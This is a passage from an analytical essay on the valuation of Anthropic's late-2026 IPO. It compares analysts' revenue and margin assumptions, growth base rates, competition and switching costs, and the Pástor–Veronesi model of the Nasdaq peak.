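Even in the base case, Anthropic was worth less than private investors had paid. The offer price five months later was near the top of the bull case. On the assumptions Rolfes used for $965 billion, a valuation of $1.55 trillion requires revenue of $550 billion to $720 billion in 2030. Even if Anthropic met its 2028 forecast, its revenue would have to grow by at least 68% a year for the next two years to reach that range. Rolfes would presumably have raised his scenarios by November, after several more months of fast growth and the new cash from the IPO.

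His cash flow margins look too high for the gross margins he pairs them with. Even in the most favourable combination, a 50% gross margin and a 30% free cash flow margin, Anthropic would need a pre-tax profit of 40% of revenue if tax were a quarter of profit. That would leave 10% of revenue for staff, marketing, cloud providers' commissions and everything else, and Anthropic spent 10% of revenue on staff alone in the third quarter. At a free cash flow margin of 20%, justifying the $965 billion valuation would require revenue of $600 billion to $675 billion in 2030, much more than he estimated.

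Rolfes was right that the gross margin can change the valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars. He estimated the margin by subtracting all compute costs from revenue. By that measure, it was 42% in the third quarter, within the range his base case requires. If it had been below 35%, he would have cut his estimate of fair value by at least 70%.

### Damodaran's two calculations

Damodaran did both a reverse valuation and an ordinary one. For the reverse valuation, in his August slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, he started from the rumoured IPO price of $2 trillion. He assumed that Anthropic would have an operating margin of 30% after tax and a cost of capital of 10%, the return that its shareholders and lenders together require. It would then need close to $1.2 trillion of revenue if the AI market takes ten years to mature, and close to $2 trillion if it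 takes fifteen. The longer wait raises the revenue needed because investors must earn 10% on their money in each extra year.

In October, Damodaran (2026) worked forwards from Anthropic's disclosures to a value. *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* sorts those disclosures into the inputs a valuation needs: revenue growth, profitability, reinvestment and risk. He valued the company at $1.48 trillion, or about $80 a share if spread over 18.6 billion shares, assuming revenue of nearly $1 trillion in 2036. As 金融界 reported, he also assumed that the operating margin reaches 27.5%, that the cost of capital is 9.74%, and that each dollar of investment adds three dollars of yearly revenue.

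Assuming each dollar invested adds three dollars of yearly revenue, Anthropic would have to invest about $320 billion over the decade to add roughly $960 billion of yearly revenue. That investment seems low for a business that uses so much computing capacity because Anthropic rents most of the capacity, and rent is an operating cost that reduces its margin. The harder condition is the 27.5% operating margin, which Anthropic has to reach after paying that rent. If it owned more of its data centres, it would have to invest more but might earn a higher margin.

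Damodaran also recorded a credit rating of BB+, one step below investment grade, and warned that the compute commitments put Anthropic at risk of default. His cost of capital is nevertheless lower than the 12% Rolfes used. Discounting the same 2036 value at 12% would reduce its present value by about 18%, and by more if investors in 2036 also demanded 12%.

His range for 2036 revenue, $200 billion to $1.5 trillion, is much wider than any reasonable range for the cost of capital. If Anthropic's value changed in proportion to that revenue, it would be worth between about $0.3 trillion and $2.2 trillion today. The low end is a little too pessimistic because the company has so much cash, but it also assumes that the company would have the same margin with a fifth of the expected revenue.

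### How large is the market?

Damodaran wrote that Anthropic's value depends on how large the market for AI products becomes and how much of it the company wins. Companies and their bankers often estimate market size as a "total addressable market", the most that customers could spend on a type of product. Anthropic's estimate was $30 trillion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth 30 trillion* (2026). One argument for such a figure is that Claude can do some jobs from start to finish, so its market is everything employers pay people to do those jobs. SpaceX had estimated its own market at $28.5 trillion, and bankers put xAI's at $22 trillion, a figure Damodaran called "more hallucination than estimate". Uber claimed $6 trillion in 2019 by counting the mileage of all private cars and public transport in the world.

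$700 billion is just over 2% of $30 trillion in wages, but wages are a poor measure of what an AI company can charge. A business that replaces $100 of labour with Claude does so to spend less than $100, and competition between models pushes the price down towards the cost of running them.

The investment firm Needham used a smaller figure. It thought the AI market could reach 10% of a $56 trillion labour market, or $5.6 trillion, as 中财网's *华尔街力挺AI黑马Anthropic 目标价150美元* (2026) reported. Anthropic would need one-eighth of that to reach $700 billion. Citizens cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI spending will rise from $1.8 trillion in 2025 to $7 trillion in 2030. Gartner's total includes chips and servers, so a frontier company can't compete for all of it.

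Other companies' prices also depend on this market, not just Anthropic's. In August, Damodaran put the combined market value of companies selling AI products and services at $5 trillion, which he thought was probably too low. With an average operating margin of 20%, the group would need $5 trillion of revenue in ten years for investors to break even, or more than $8 trillion in fifteen. The ten-year figure is about 90% of the market that Needham, which recommends buying Anthropic's shares, considered possible.

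On the assumptions used for Anthropic, OpenAI would need about $560 billion of revenue in 2035 to justify its latest private valuation of $1.25 trillion. Together, the two companies would need almost $1.3 trillion of revenue that year. An investor could find either target plausible but doubt that both companies will reach theirs, because they sell to many of the same customers.

### Why the estimates differ

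The table compares the published calculations with the worked example. For Damodaran's figures, the final-year multiple follows from his other assumptions. The October multiple assumes a 25% tax rate on profit.

| Calculation | Valuation | Return | Profit margin | Multiple in final year | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolfes, June | $965 billion | 12% | 30–35% (free cash flow) | 11 | $345–450 billion in 2030 | $0.36–0.47 |
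| Damodaran, August | $2 trillion | 10% | 30% (operating, after tax) | 14 | $1.2 trillion in ten years | $0.60 |
| Ahn | $2 trillion | 10% | 25% (free cash flow) | 25 | $725 billion by 2036 | $0.36 |
| Damodaran, October | $1.48 trillion | 9.74% | 27.5% (operating) | 18 | about $1 trillion in 2036 | $0.68 |
| Worked example | $1.55 trillion | 10% | 25% (net) | 25 | $700 billion in 2035 | $0.45 |

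Chan Ahn's calculation, shown in the table, appeared on the site of the broker Webull. Ahn and Damodaran both tested a price of $2 trillion with a 10% return, but Damodaran's revenue requirement was about 65% higher, even though he assumed a higher margin, which reduces the revenue needed. The gap comes mostly from the multiple, because Ahn assumed that investors in 2036 will pay 25 times cash flow, while Damodaran's figures imply about 14 times profit. The rest comes from timing, since Ahn's result is consistent with a wait of slightly under nine years and Damodaran allowed ten. When Ahn raised the return to 13%, his revenue requirement increased to $950 billion, still less than Damodaran's.

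In effect, they disagree about how fast Anthropic will be growing in ten years. If it is still growing quickly, a multiple of 25 is reasonable. If the AI market has matured, as Damodaran assumed, investors have no reason to pay so much. Rolfes's estimate requires so much revenue so soon because he used the lowest multiple and assumed growth would slow to 3% after 2030.

A price-to-sales ratio also implies a multiple of earnings, which depends on the profit margin. Tunguz calculated that Anthropic would overtake Nvidia, then worth $4.8 trillion, once it had $200 billion of revenue, because 25 times $200 billion is $5 trillion. The worked example values the same revenue at $1.25 trillion, because 25 times earnings at a 25% margin is 6.25 times sales. At that margin, Tunguz's ratio is equivalent to 100 times earnings. Nvidia was valued at 22 times sales, but its margin was above 50%.

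Cape Fear Advisors used the same relationship to calculate the buyer's return instead of the required revenue. It assumed a price of $2 trillion and that, after the coming year, Anthropic's revenue would grow as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. If revenue in the coming year is $82 billion, the buyer earns 2.2–4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% available on US government bonds. If it is $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4–13.9%. Paying $1.55 trillion instead would add about 2.6 percentage points to each of these returns. When growth is this fast, whether the purchase is a good one can depend on a single year's revenue, and Anthropic had published only a few quarters of accounts when investors had to choose.

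### What analysts expected after the listing

A stock analyst's price target is usually the price they expect a share to reach within about a year. Some analysts recommended Anthropic before it listed, with targets of up to $105, but they disagreed on its fair value and on when to buy, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic尚未上市便获“买入”评级 机构目标价最高达105美元* (2026). By the first day of trading, the average target across five "buy" ratings was about $116. Dina (2026), in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*, noted that these early ratings came from firms outside the deal, which earned no fee from selling the shares. The banks that run an IPO customarily wait 25 days before their own analysts publish, so their first opinions on Anthropic would come in mid-December.

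The last column below uses the worked example's assumptions for an investor who buys at the target price a year after the IPO and wants a return of 10% a year until late 2035.

| Firm | Target | Above the offer price | Revenue needed in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedbush | $120 | 45% | $900 billion |
| Citizens | $125 | 51% | $940 billion |
| Needham | $150 | 81% | $1.13 trillion |
| Melius | $155 | 87% | $1.16 trillion |
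| Highest published target | $300 | 261% | $2.25 trillion |

Wedbush set a target of $120 a share for Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Wedbush Initiates Anthropic Coverage With Outperform Rating, Sets $120 Target* (2026). The highest target is $300, according to BFM Bourse's *L'analyste le plus optimiste sur Anthropic vise... 300 USD !*. At that price, Anthropic would be worth about $5.6 trillion.

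Melius, which gave the clearest profit assumptions, expected an operating margin above 30% and long-run earnings of more than $5 a share, as reported in 钛媒体's *Melius给予Anthropic“买入”评级，目标价155美元*. Its $155 target is about 31 times those earnings, which are still years away. In the worked example, a buyer at the $83 offer price needs earnings of $7.83 a share in 2035. If Anthropic earned $5 a share by 2030, its earnings would need to grow only about 9% a year after that, so Melius's forecast would comfortably support the offer price. The forecast offers less support for a price of $155, which would require earnings of $14.62 a share in 2035.

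Most of the published ratings were positive. According to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026), Baird's analyst, who began covering Anthropic around the start of December, thought investors were "too bearish" about AI and set a target 13% above the then-current price. If a target stays slightly above the share price as the price moves, it is weaker evidence about 2035 than it appears.

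Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 four days later. By 25 November they had fallen below $83, and analysts were calling them "a steal" (Chittum, 2026, *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’*). On 4 December they were at about $120. On the worked example's assumptions, the revenue Anthropic needs in 2035 fell from $940 billion to less than $700 billion, then rose to $1 trillion, all in about two weeks. The outlook for 2035 probably did not change that much.

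## Can revenue grow that far, and will it last?

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 30% a year for nine years to justify its offer price, even if the company kept 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. Large companies almost never grow that fast for that long, but they also almost never multiply their revenue by more than ten in a single year, as Anthropic is about to do in 2026. Other companies' histories are therefore a sensible starting point, but they can't establish whether Anthropic will sustain the growth it needs.

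### How rarely large companies keep growing fast

In *Bayes and Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) measured how fast US listed companies grew over five-year periods between 1950 and 2024. Companies that started with $8–12 billion of sales, in 2024 dollars, grew by an average of 5.7% a year, with a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points. Growth of 30% a year is about two and a half standard deviations above that average. If growth rates followed a bell curve, roughly one company in 175 would reach it. The real distribution has more extreme cases, so the true share is probably higher. But Anthropic is already several times larger than these companies, and it has to keep growing at that rate for nine years instead of five.

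The two Morgan Stanley researchers compared OpenAI's forecast growth with their data. In autumn 2025 OpenAI forecast that its revenue would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year. None of the nearly 18,900 records for companies that started at that size showed such growth. OpenAI's revenue then reached about $13 billion in 2025, well ahead of that pace, but it still had to grow 73% a year to meet the company's forecast of $200 billion for 2030. No company that started with at least $6.5 billion in sales had grown that fast either.

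An event with no precedent can still happen, so Mauboussin and Callahan started from a probability below 0.1%, using rules of thumb for such events, such as dividing three by the number of records. Counting records overstates the evidence, because they overlap and come from only 2,229 companies. Dividing three by the number of companies instead gives 0.13%, which is about eight times the result from dividing by records but still very small.

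Nvidia came close to the growth OpenAI needs. Its sales rose from $10.9 billion in the financial year ending January 2020 to $130.5 billion five years later, or 64% a year. An analyst who relied on base rates in 2020 would have dismissed a forecast of that growth. But Nvidia grew by selling chips for AI, so its success isn't independent evidence that the AI companies' own customers will keep paying.

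Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026) gives reasons to adjust the odds in both directions. People took up ChatGPT very quickly, and companies whose main assets are software and ideas have shown they can grow fast. But the sample already includes many disruptive technologies, and most of the fastest growers grew by buying other companies. Anthropic has grown by selling more of its own product, which makes its growth more impressive but also harder to sustain.

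One exceptional year can also change the odds a great deal. At the end of 2025, Anthropic needed to grow 65% a year for ten years to reach $700 billion in 2035. If it takes in about $53 billion in 2026, as its October run rate suggests, it needs 33% a year for the remaining nine. (The figure is 30% when the starting point is annualised third-quarter revenue.)

In August, two writers for the research group Epoch AI, You and Bye, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were growing about as fast as any company of their size ever had, or faster. Because Anthropic had been overtaking OpenAI, they also looked at the companies' combined run-rate revenue, which tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

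You and Bye thought this might be a one-off jump, caused by coding agents becoming good enough for everyday work in late 2025. OpenAI had a similar jump when ChatGPT came out. Its revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, then growth slowed to threefold in 2024. But each gain in ability may instead open up new kinds of work and start another wave of adoption, so revenue could keep growing quickly as long as the models improve.

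Anthropic's latest run rate is $81 billion and OpenAI's is about $50 billion, for a total of about $131 billion. That is 25% more than the August total, roughly three months earlier. At that pace, revenue would multiply by about 2.4 in a year. Growth has slowed since the summer but is still far above anything in the Morgan Stanley data.

In *After the Anthropic IPO*, Brian Gracely, a host of The Enterprise AI Show, modeled how fast Anthropic must grow to break even. In his model, revenue grows 70% in 2027, and growth slows to 30% by 2030. Gracely thought this was reasonable because Amazon's cloud business had grown that way in its early days. Amazon's cloud sales did grow 70% in 2015 and about 30% in 2020, but they were only $7.9 billion in 2015, while Anthropic's revenue would be about $90 billion in 2027. If growth slowed evenly, Anthropic would have about $260 billion of revenue in 2030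 and would then need to grow 22% a year to reach $700 billion in 2035.

### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, with the sharpest slowdown in late summer. Its revenue run rate was $65 billion at the end of July, about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion at the end of October, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) and earlier reports. It grew about 4.5% a month in August and September, then 14% in October.

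In *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) spotted the change in mid-October, before the October figure came out. He suggested that August might have been a slow month, that Anthropic might lack the capacity to serve everyone, or that demand might be weakening as companies turned to cheaper Chinese models.

The accounts give some support to the capacity explanation. Anthropic paid a premium for $5.0 billion of short-term compute that quarter, which it would have had little reason to do if demand had been weak. But some of that compute may have gone to research.

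The $600 million of price reductions and discounts had only a small effect on quarterly growth, which would have been 52% without them instead of 47%. Nolan suggested that competitors' lower prices may have forced the cuts, but that is an inference from the filing.

OpenAI's recovery probably mattered more. It released a new model in July and became more competitive in some uses, according to 虎嗅网's *AI交易，增速开始不及预期* (2026). The article also reported that Meta and Microsoft, both important customers, were using more of their own AI tools, and that Anthropic had chosen to limit revenue connected with distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output). Mowshowitz also blamed a period of weaker model quality. He wrote that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and that Anthropic's Fable model had problems over data retention. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter,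 and it did in October.

The two companies' run rates fit the explanation that customers put their new spending into whichever company has the better model at the time. OpenAI's run rate grew by more than 70% during the third quarter, while Anthropic's growth was slowing. OpenAI's then stayed flat in October and November, while Anthropic's jumped in October. A few months of data from two companies can't prove the explanation, but if it is right, each company can count on its growth only while it has the better model.

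October's jump also calls for caution because four strong weeks can raise Anthropic's run rate quickly. The company multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, then adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. Its filing warned that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. In October, investors said Anthropic still expected a run rate of $110 billion by the end of the year, according to a Reuters report that 虎嗅网 relayed. To reach that from $81 billion, the run rate would have to grow by more than 16% a month in November and December.

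### How easily can customers switch?

In June, Rolfes argued that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is hard to replace because businesses have built it into their compliance procedures and the automated systems that test and release their software. He thought a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, but switching costs last. He put Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54%.

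He also gave its annual recurring revenue as $2.5 billion and growing. That was only about 5% of Anthropic's run rate at the time, so either the figure was out of date or most of the revenue came from products for which he made a weaker case. Many customers connect their own software to Claude, and a developer can often replace the model in a simple program by changing a few lines of code. Replacing an agent takes longer, because the company has to retest instructions, permissions and safety checks.

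Customers can also stay with Claude but spend less, by using it for difficult steps and sending routine ones to a model that costs a tenth as much. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026) argued in July that the winner will be whoever owns the application through which agents reach a company's systems, because the owner decides which model handles each step. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell such applications. If businesses use Anthropic's, Anthropic can earn money on the easy steps as well as the hard ones. If they build their own, or buy one from a neutral supplier, they can choose between competing models at every step.

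Market-share data suggest that customers do switch providers. Ramp, which provides company payment cards and can see what its customers buy, found that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic could presumably lose that lead as quickly as it gained it. But its run rate rose by about 9% between the end of July and the end of September, even though many users preferred its rivals' models during that time, so its customers evidently didn't leave in large numbers.

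### Is reliability worth a higher price?

Businesses may pay more for a model that fails less often. To test this, Rolfes calculated the cost of a completed task instead of the cost of a token. His formula is

cost per completed task = (c + F × (1 − p)) ÷ p

where c is the cost of tokens for one attempt, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and F the cost of dealing with a failure. He set F at $17, about ten minutes of an employee's time, and assumed a task that uses 60,000 tokens of input and 12,000 of output. The last column of the table gives his results, and the two columns before it apply his formula to cheaper failures.

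| Model | Assumed success rate | Tokens per attempt | Failure costs nothing | Failure costs $1 | Failure costs $17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | $0.60 | $0.67 | $0.78 | $2.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 88% | $0.26 | $0.30 | $0.44 | $2.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 75% | $0.13 | $0.17 | $0.50 | $5.83 |

When failures are expensive, using the cheapest models ends up costing the most. Cheap models are the better choice for first drafts or internal searches, where someone can discard a bad answer in seconds. Rolfes estimated that slightly more than half of business spending on agents goes to work where reliability matters enough to justify the higher price of a more reliable model.

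Rolfes's argument is weakest in its success rates, which he assumed. Muse Spark would match Opus's cost per finished task if it succeeded 87.6% of the time. Gemini nearly matches it already, and if it were as reliable as Opus, it would finish the task for $2.18, or 15% less than Opus. The argument therefore supports a high price for a model that is far more reliable than its rivals, but hardly any premium for one that leads by two percentage points. Rolfes accepted that his conclusion would change if independent tests showed that the cheap models were that close.

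The calculation also treats retries as independent, but a model that misunderstands a task is likely to misunderstand it again. Rolfes thought this assumption made the cheap models look better than they are. But a business can try a cheap model first and send the failed tasks to Claude instead of retrying with the same model. This option limits what Anthropic can charge for the easier tasks.

### Downloadable models a few months behind

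Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers, so its developer can't charge for each use. The best of these models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Critics conclude that AI models are becoming a commodity and that competition will push their prices down to the cost of running them.

In *The moat is moot*, the blogger Nicolas (2026) agrees with the critics about individual models but thinks they are wrong about the companies. The price of any given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. The price of a million tokens at the level of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, fell from $60 in 2021 to $0.06 in 2024. He thinks the companies are in a race, and that what matters is who stays ahead.

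If prices fall tenfold each year at a steady rate, a customer who can wait three months for the same ability pays 44% less, and one who can wait six months pays 68% less. A frontier company with a short lead can therefore charge its full price only to customers for whom the newest model is worth much more than one a few months older.

So far enough customers have thought so. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that ranked second among 105 models at a fraction of its rivals' prices, and Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in a day. Anthropic's run rate was then about $1 billion and has since grown roughly eightyfold. Its prices have also fallen far more slowly than the price of a fixed level of ability. Price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by $600 million, or about 3.4%, not counting any savings customers made by moving to cheaper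 versions of Claude.

Other data are less favorable to Anthropic. An index of its token prices had reached a record low by mid-October, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* (2026). The article also cited Ramp data showing that businesses' use of AI was growing fast while their spending was flat at best, and attributed this to open models gaining share. Ramp's data cover only its own customers. About 250 businesses spend more than $10 million a year on Claude, according to Rijo, and few of them are likely to pay by company card. Still, if smaller businesses are already getting more AI for the same money, larger ones can too.

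### Rivals that can sell at a loss

Rolfes estimated that a frontier model costs $6–8 per million output tokens to run. At Opus's list price of $25, that leaves a gross margin of about 70%. At the $4.25 Meta charges for Muse Spark, the margin is about −65%, a loss Meta can cover with advertising income. Rolfes was more worried about Google, which also has advertising income, designs its own chips, and has a frontier model that it sold at $12 per million output tokens.

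If Anthropic had to match Google's price of $12 per million tokens, customers would have to use slightly more than twice as many tokens to keep its revenue the same. With a running cost of $7, its gross profit per million tokens would fall from $18 to $5, so usage would have to rise 3.6 times to keep gross profit the same. Steady sales growth therefore wouldn't rule out a price war, because a price war would reduce profit much more than revenue.

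Rivals can have a reason to compete even if they don't make money on models. An interviewer in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* noted that Nvidia is reportedly developing open models, and a chip company gains from cheap models if people buy more chips to run them. Google, however, has a reason to avoid a price war with Anthropic. It owns a large stake in Anthropic and sells it computing capacity, so losses on both would partly offset any business it won.

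OpenAI competes partly by offering generous usage limits. In *Is revenue the wrong way to value AI?*, Albergotti (2026) found in April that he could work longer on OpenAI's coding agent than on Claude Code before hitting his subscription's limits. He argued that revenue is a poor guide to who will win, since a company can give some up now to have more customers later. But unlimited use on a flat fee is expensive, because a few people who run very long tasks can use up the profit from many light users, as MBI Deep Dives' *The Fat-Tailed Economics of AI* explains. OpenAI lost about $1.40 for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, so its generous limits are at least partly funded by investors and can last only as long as they are willing to keep paying.

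Large compute commitments could also start a price war. A company that has to pay for its chips whether or not it uses them is better off selling spare capacity cheaply than leaving it idle. Mauboussin and Callahan suggested that AI companies announce huge plans partly to discourage competitors from building. If every company builds anyway, they will all have too much capacity to fill at the same time.

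### Software budgets or wages?

Companies worldwide spend a little over $1 trillion a year on software. If Anthropic's revenue could come only from those budgets, $700 billion would be an implausible target. Its supporters therefore measure the market by wages instead, as Anthropic did in its $30 trillion estimate.

Anthropic has so far had its greatest success in programming. Albergotti puts the number of software developers worldwide at 27–47 million. To reach $700 billion from them alone, Anthropic would need $15,000–26,000 a year from each one, including those who use a competitor or work in countries where that is a full salary. Its October run rate is equivalent to $1,700–3,000 per developer. Programming could therefore support much more growth, but most of the revenue that the offer price requires has to come from other work.

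Gracely asked how a company built around Claude Code would reach industries such as retail, energy and healthcare. His co-host, Brandon Whichard, thought that would depend on models improving enough to attract people who find today's tools too hard. Programming suits agents unusually well because a computer can run the code and immediately check whether it works. An agent that negotiates with suppliers or plans a patient's care gets slower and less certain feedback, and its mistakes are more serious. Better models would help, but businesses would also have to reorganise the work and decide who is responsible for an agent's mistakes.

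You and Bye were more confident about the market as a whole. They thought that if the two companies' combined revenue passed $300 billion a year by August 2027 and models then stopped improving, AI would still become a trillion-dollar industry as more people adopted existing AI. But the two companies need almost $1.3 trillion in combined revenue in 2035 to justify both valuations, so they would still fall short unless models kept improving. If progress stopped, open models would also catch up within months, and the frontier companies would find it hard to keep their margins.

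### Can customers show a return?

Suppose an engineer costs an employer $250,000 a year and uses $25,000 of tokens. The tokens pay for themselves if they raise the value of the engineer's work by at least 10%, which should be easy if the agents work as well as their users believe. But businesses can count tokens and lines of code much more easily than they can measure the value of the work, and some have been rewarding the counts instead of the value.

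In spring 2026, Meta's employees were competing to use the most tokens, according to MBI Deep Dives, which cited The Information. They used 60 trillion in 30 days. At the July list price for text sent to Claude Opus, those tokens would cost about $300 million. Meta probably paid much less, because it also uses other models and suppliers charge less for text that a model rereads. Employees in such a contest have an incentive to give agents work that nobody needs. By autumn, Meta was moving more of its work to its own tools.

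Some other organisations had already reduced their use of Claude Code because of the cost, according to the research firm Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. Matt Rogers, who runs the home-appliance company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating" for the AI companies.

Both warnings date from around the middle of the year, and Anthropic's revenue has grown considerably since then. More careful customers may have replaced the wasteful ones, or the waste may have continued elsewhere. Total revenue doesn't show which happened, because it includes money spent to win an office contest as well as money spent to replace a contractor.

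### Regulation, safety and lawsuits

Anthropic also warns investors in its amended prospectus that it may "imminently" meet a threshold in its own safety policy, defined as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo). Meeting the threshold brings extra safety requirements, which could delay new models. But the same acceleration would help Anthropic stay ahead of cheaper rivals, so investors can't easily tell whether revenue would rise or fall.

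Shareholders would have little say over a delay. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance their financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI, and the interests of people its conduct affects. An independent trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down how much Anthropic would give up for safety, and noted that the company would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

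Anthropic's slower growth over the summer gives a rough idea of how much revenue a delay would cost. If Anthropic grew for three months at October's rate of 14% a month, its annual run rate would rise from $81 billion to $120 billion. At the 4.5% a month of August and September, when its models compared badly with OpenAI's, it would reach $92 billion. One bad quarter would therefore leave the run rate $28 billion lower, although some of that revenue would return with the next good model.

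A safety incident could reduce revenue faster than a delay would. Companies give agents access to their files and systems, and if an agent did serious damage at one company, others could switch theirs off the same day, since most pay by use. Regulation would probably do less harm if it applied to every developer, because customers would have nowhere better to go. It could even help the largest companies, which can more easily afford lawyers and testing. Rules that allowed a cheap foreign model but delayed Claude would do much more harm.

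Lawsuits have been expensive but affordable. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. That was about a third of its revenue for the year, but would be less than a tenth of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A court order that stopped Anthropic from selling a model would be more serious than a fine, for the same reason that a delay would be.

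### Telling lasting revenue from a spending surge

Many of Anthropic's customers began spending heavily in the first half of 2026 and haven't yet been through a full budget year. The best evidence of whether that revenue will last will be how much those customers spend in 2027, counting the ones that leave. Anthropic's net revenue retention can't show this, because it can stay high even when many customers leave.

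| What to watch | If revenue is durable | If it was a surge |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who joined in early 2026 | Most spend as much or more a year later | Many cut back when they review their budgets |
| Tokens sold and average price | Usage grows faster than prices fall | Usage grows, but revenue doesn't |
| Kinds of work | A rising share comes from outside programming | Programming levels off and nothing replaces it |
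| A better model from a rival | Anthropic's growth slows | Anthropic's revenue falls |
| Contracted future sales | They grow faster than revenue | Customers avoid commitments |

Albergotti wanted to know how many tokens each company produces a day, how many it sells, and at what average price. Whichard proposed dividing customers' spending into new businesses, replacement of existing software, automation of jobs, and scientific discovery. Anthropic doesn't publish most of these figures. Whichard's breakdown would help show how long the revenue might last. A company that pays for Claude with money saved by cancelling other software or leaving a post unfilled would have to buy the software again or fill the post if it stopped, whereas one that pays from an experimental budget can stop at any time.

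The next run-rate figure will be hard to interpret. If Anthropic calculates it at the end of December, the 28-day window will include Christmas, and the company has warned that holidays affect usage. The figure could be low only because people were away from work, or high because of a new model. Revenue for the first quarter of 2027 will be easier to judge, because it covers three months and comes after many businesses have set new budgets.

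## Could so high a price be rational when the future is uncertain?

Nobody can yet tell how long Anthropic's growth will last. That uncertainty can justify paying more for its shares, because growth compounds. If revenue starts at $68 billion a year and grows 30% a year for nine years, it reaches about $720 billion. If growth is instead equally likely to be 20% or 40% a year, revenue reaches either $350 billion or $1.4 trillion, which average about $880 billion. Expected revenue is 22% higher, even though average growth is the same.

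The effect is stronger in the constant-growth formula, applied earlier to profits and here to dividends:

price ÷ dividend = 1 ÷ (r − g)

If buyers want a 10% return and expect dividends to grow 6% a year forever, they can pay 25 times next year's dividend. If growth is equally likely to be 4% or 8%, the fair multiple is either 17 or 50, which averages 33. The average is above 25 because two extra points of growth add 25 to the multiple, while two fewer points subtract only 8.

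Uncertainty about growth raises the price only if average growth stays the same. Uncertainty that only adds bad outcomes lowers it. The return buyers want also has to stay the same, which is reasonable if they can spread the risk by owning many companies. Doing so spreads the risk that one company fails, but not a risk to the whole economy.

### The Nasdaq at its peak

The technology-heavy Nasdaq share index peaked on 10 March 2000, before the dot-com crash. In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, the finance professors Pástor and Veronesi (2004) asked whether those prices were too high and answered "not necessarily". They kept that answer in the 2006 journal version.

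Many of the companies paid no dividends, so Pástor and Veronesi used the price-to-book ratio, a company's market value divided by its book value (the net assets in its accounts). In their model, Nasdaq companies can earn unusually high profits on those assets until competition arrives, after 20 years on average. From then on they are worth only their book value. Investors don't know how profitable the companies will be before competition arrives, but they learn from each year's results.

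At the peak, Nasdaq companies traded at 8.55 times book value. Suppose investors expected them to earn 3 percentage points a year more on their assets than companies on the older New York exchanges, and wanted an equity premium of 3% (the extra yearly return for holding shares in general instead of safe government debt). If investors had been certain of the 3-point advantage, the fair ratio would have been 4.87. A ratio of 8.55 would have been fair if their uncertainty about the advantage had a standard deviation of 3.38 points, which means roughly a two-in-three chance that the true figure lay between −0.4 and 6.4 points.

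Pástor and Veronesi tested whether that much doubt was plausible by looking at how much prices moved. When investors are very unsure, each piece of news changes their minds a lot. With 3.38 points of uncertainty, the model produces volatility (the usual measure of price swings) of 47% a year, compared with 25% with no uncertainty. Actual volatility was 41% in March 2000 and averaged 47% over the year. The match is evidence for their explanation, but it doesn't rule out a bubble, because speculation can also make prices both high and volatile.

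The answer also depends heavily on the equity premium. The table keeps the expected advantage at 3 points.

| Equity premium | Fair price-to-book with no uncertainty | Uncertainty needed to justify 8.55 | Resulting volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.83 | 2.1 points | 28% |
| 3% | 4.87 | 3.4 points | 47% |
| 5% | 3.05 | 4.6 points | 76% |
| 6% | 2.29 | 5.2 points | 97% |

Pástor and Veronesi put the average equity premium for 1962–2002 at about 5%. At that level, uncertainty large enough to justify the price would have made share prices swing much more than they did, unless investors also expected a profit advantage of about 5 percentage points. The defence of Nasdaq prices therefore assumes that investors accepted an unusually low return, as several studies of the period found.

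Some individual companies' prices were harder to justify. Amazon's price required investors to expect a profit advantage of about 10 points, even though its annual losses exceeded its book value. Yahoo traded at 78 times book value, but its price implied only a one-in-152 chance of matching Microsoft's earlier profitability over the next 12 years.

Even the later fall in prices is consistent with the model. Nasdaq companies' profitability dropped from 9% in 1999 to −3% in 2000. An investor who learned from this as the model assumes would have cut the expected advantage from 3 points to 0.9, which would have lowered the fair price-to-book ratio from 6.9 to 3.4. The actual ratio fell to 3.5. Pástor and Veronesi argued that neither the high prices nor the fall proves investors were irrational, though they didn't claim that investors were fully rational.

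### Why shares can fall when a technology succeeds

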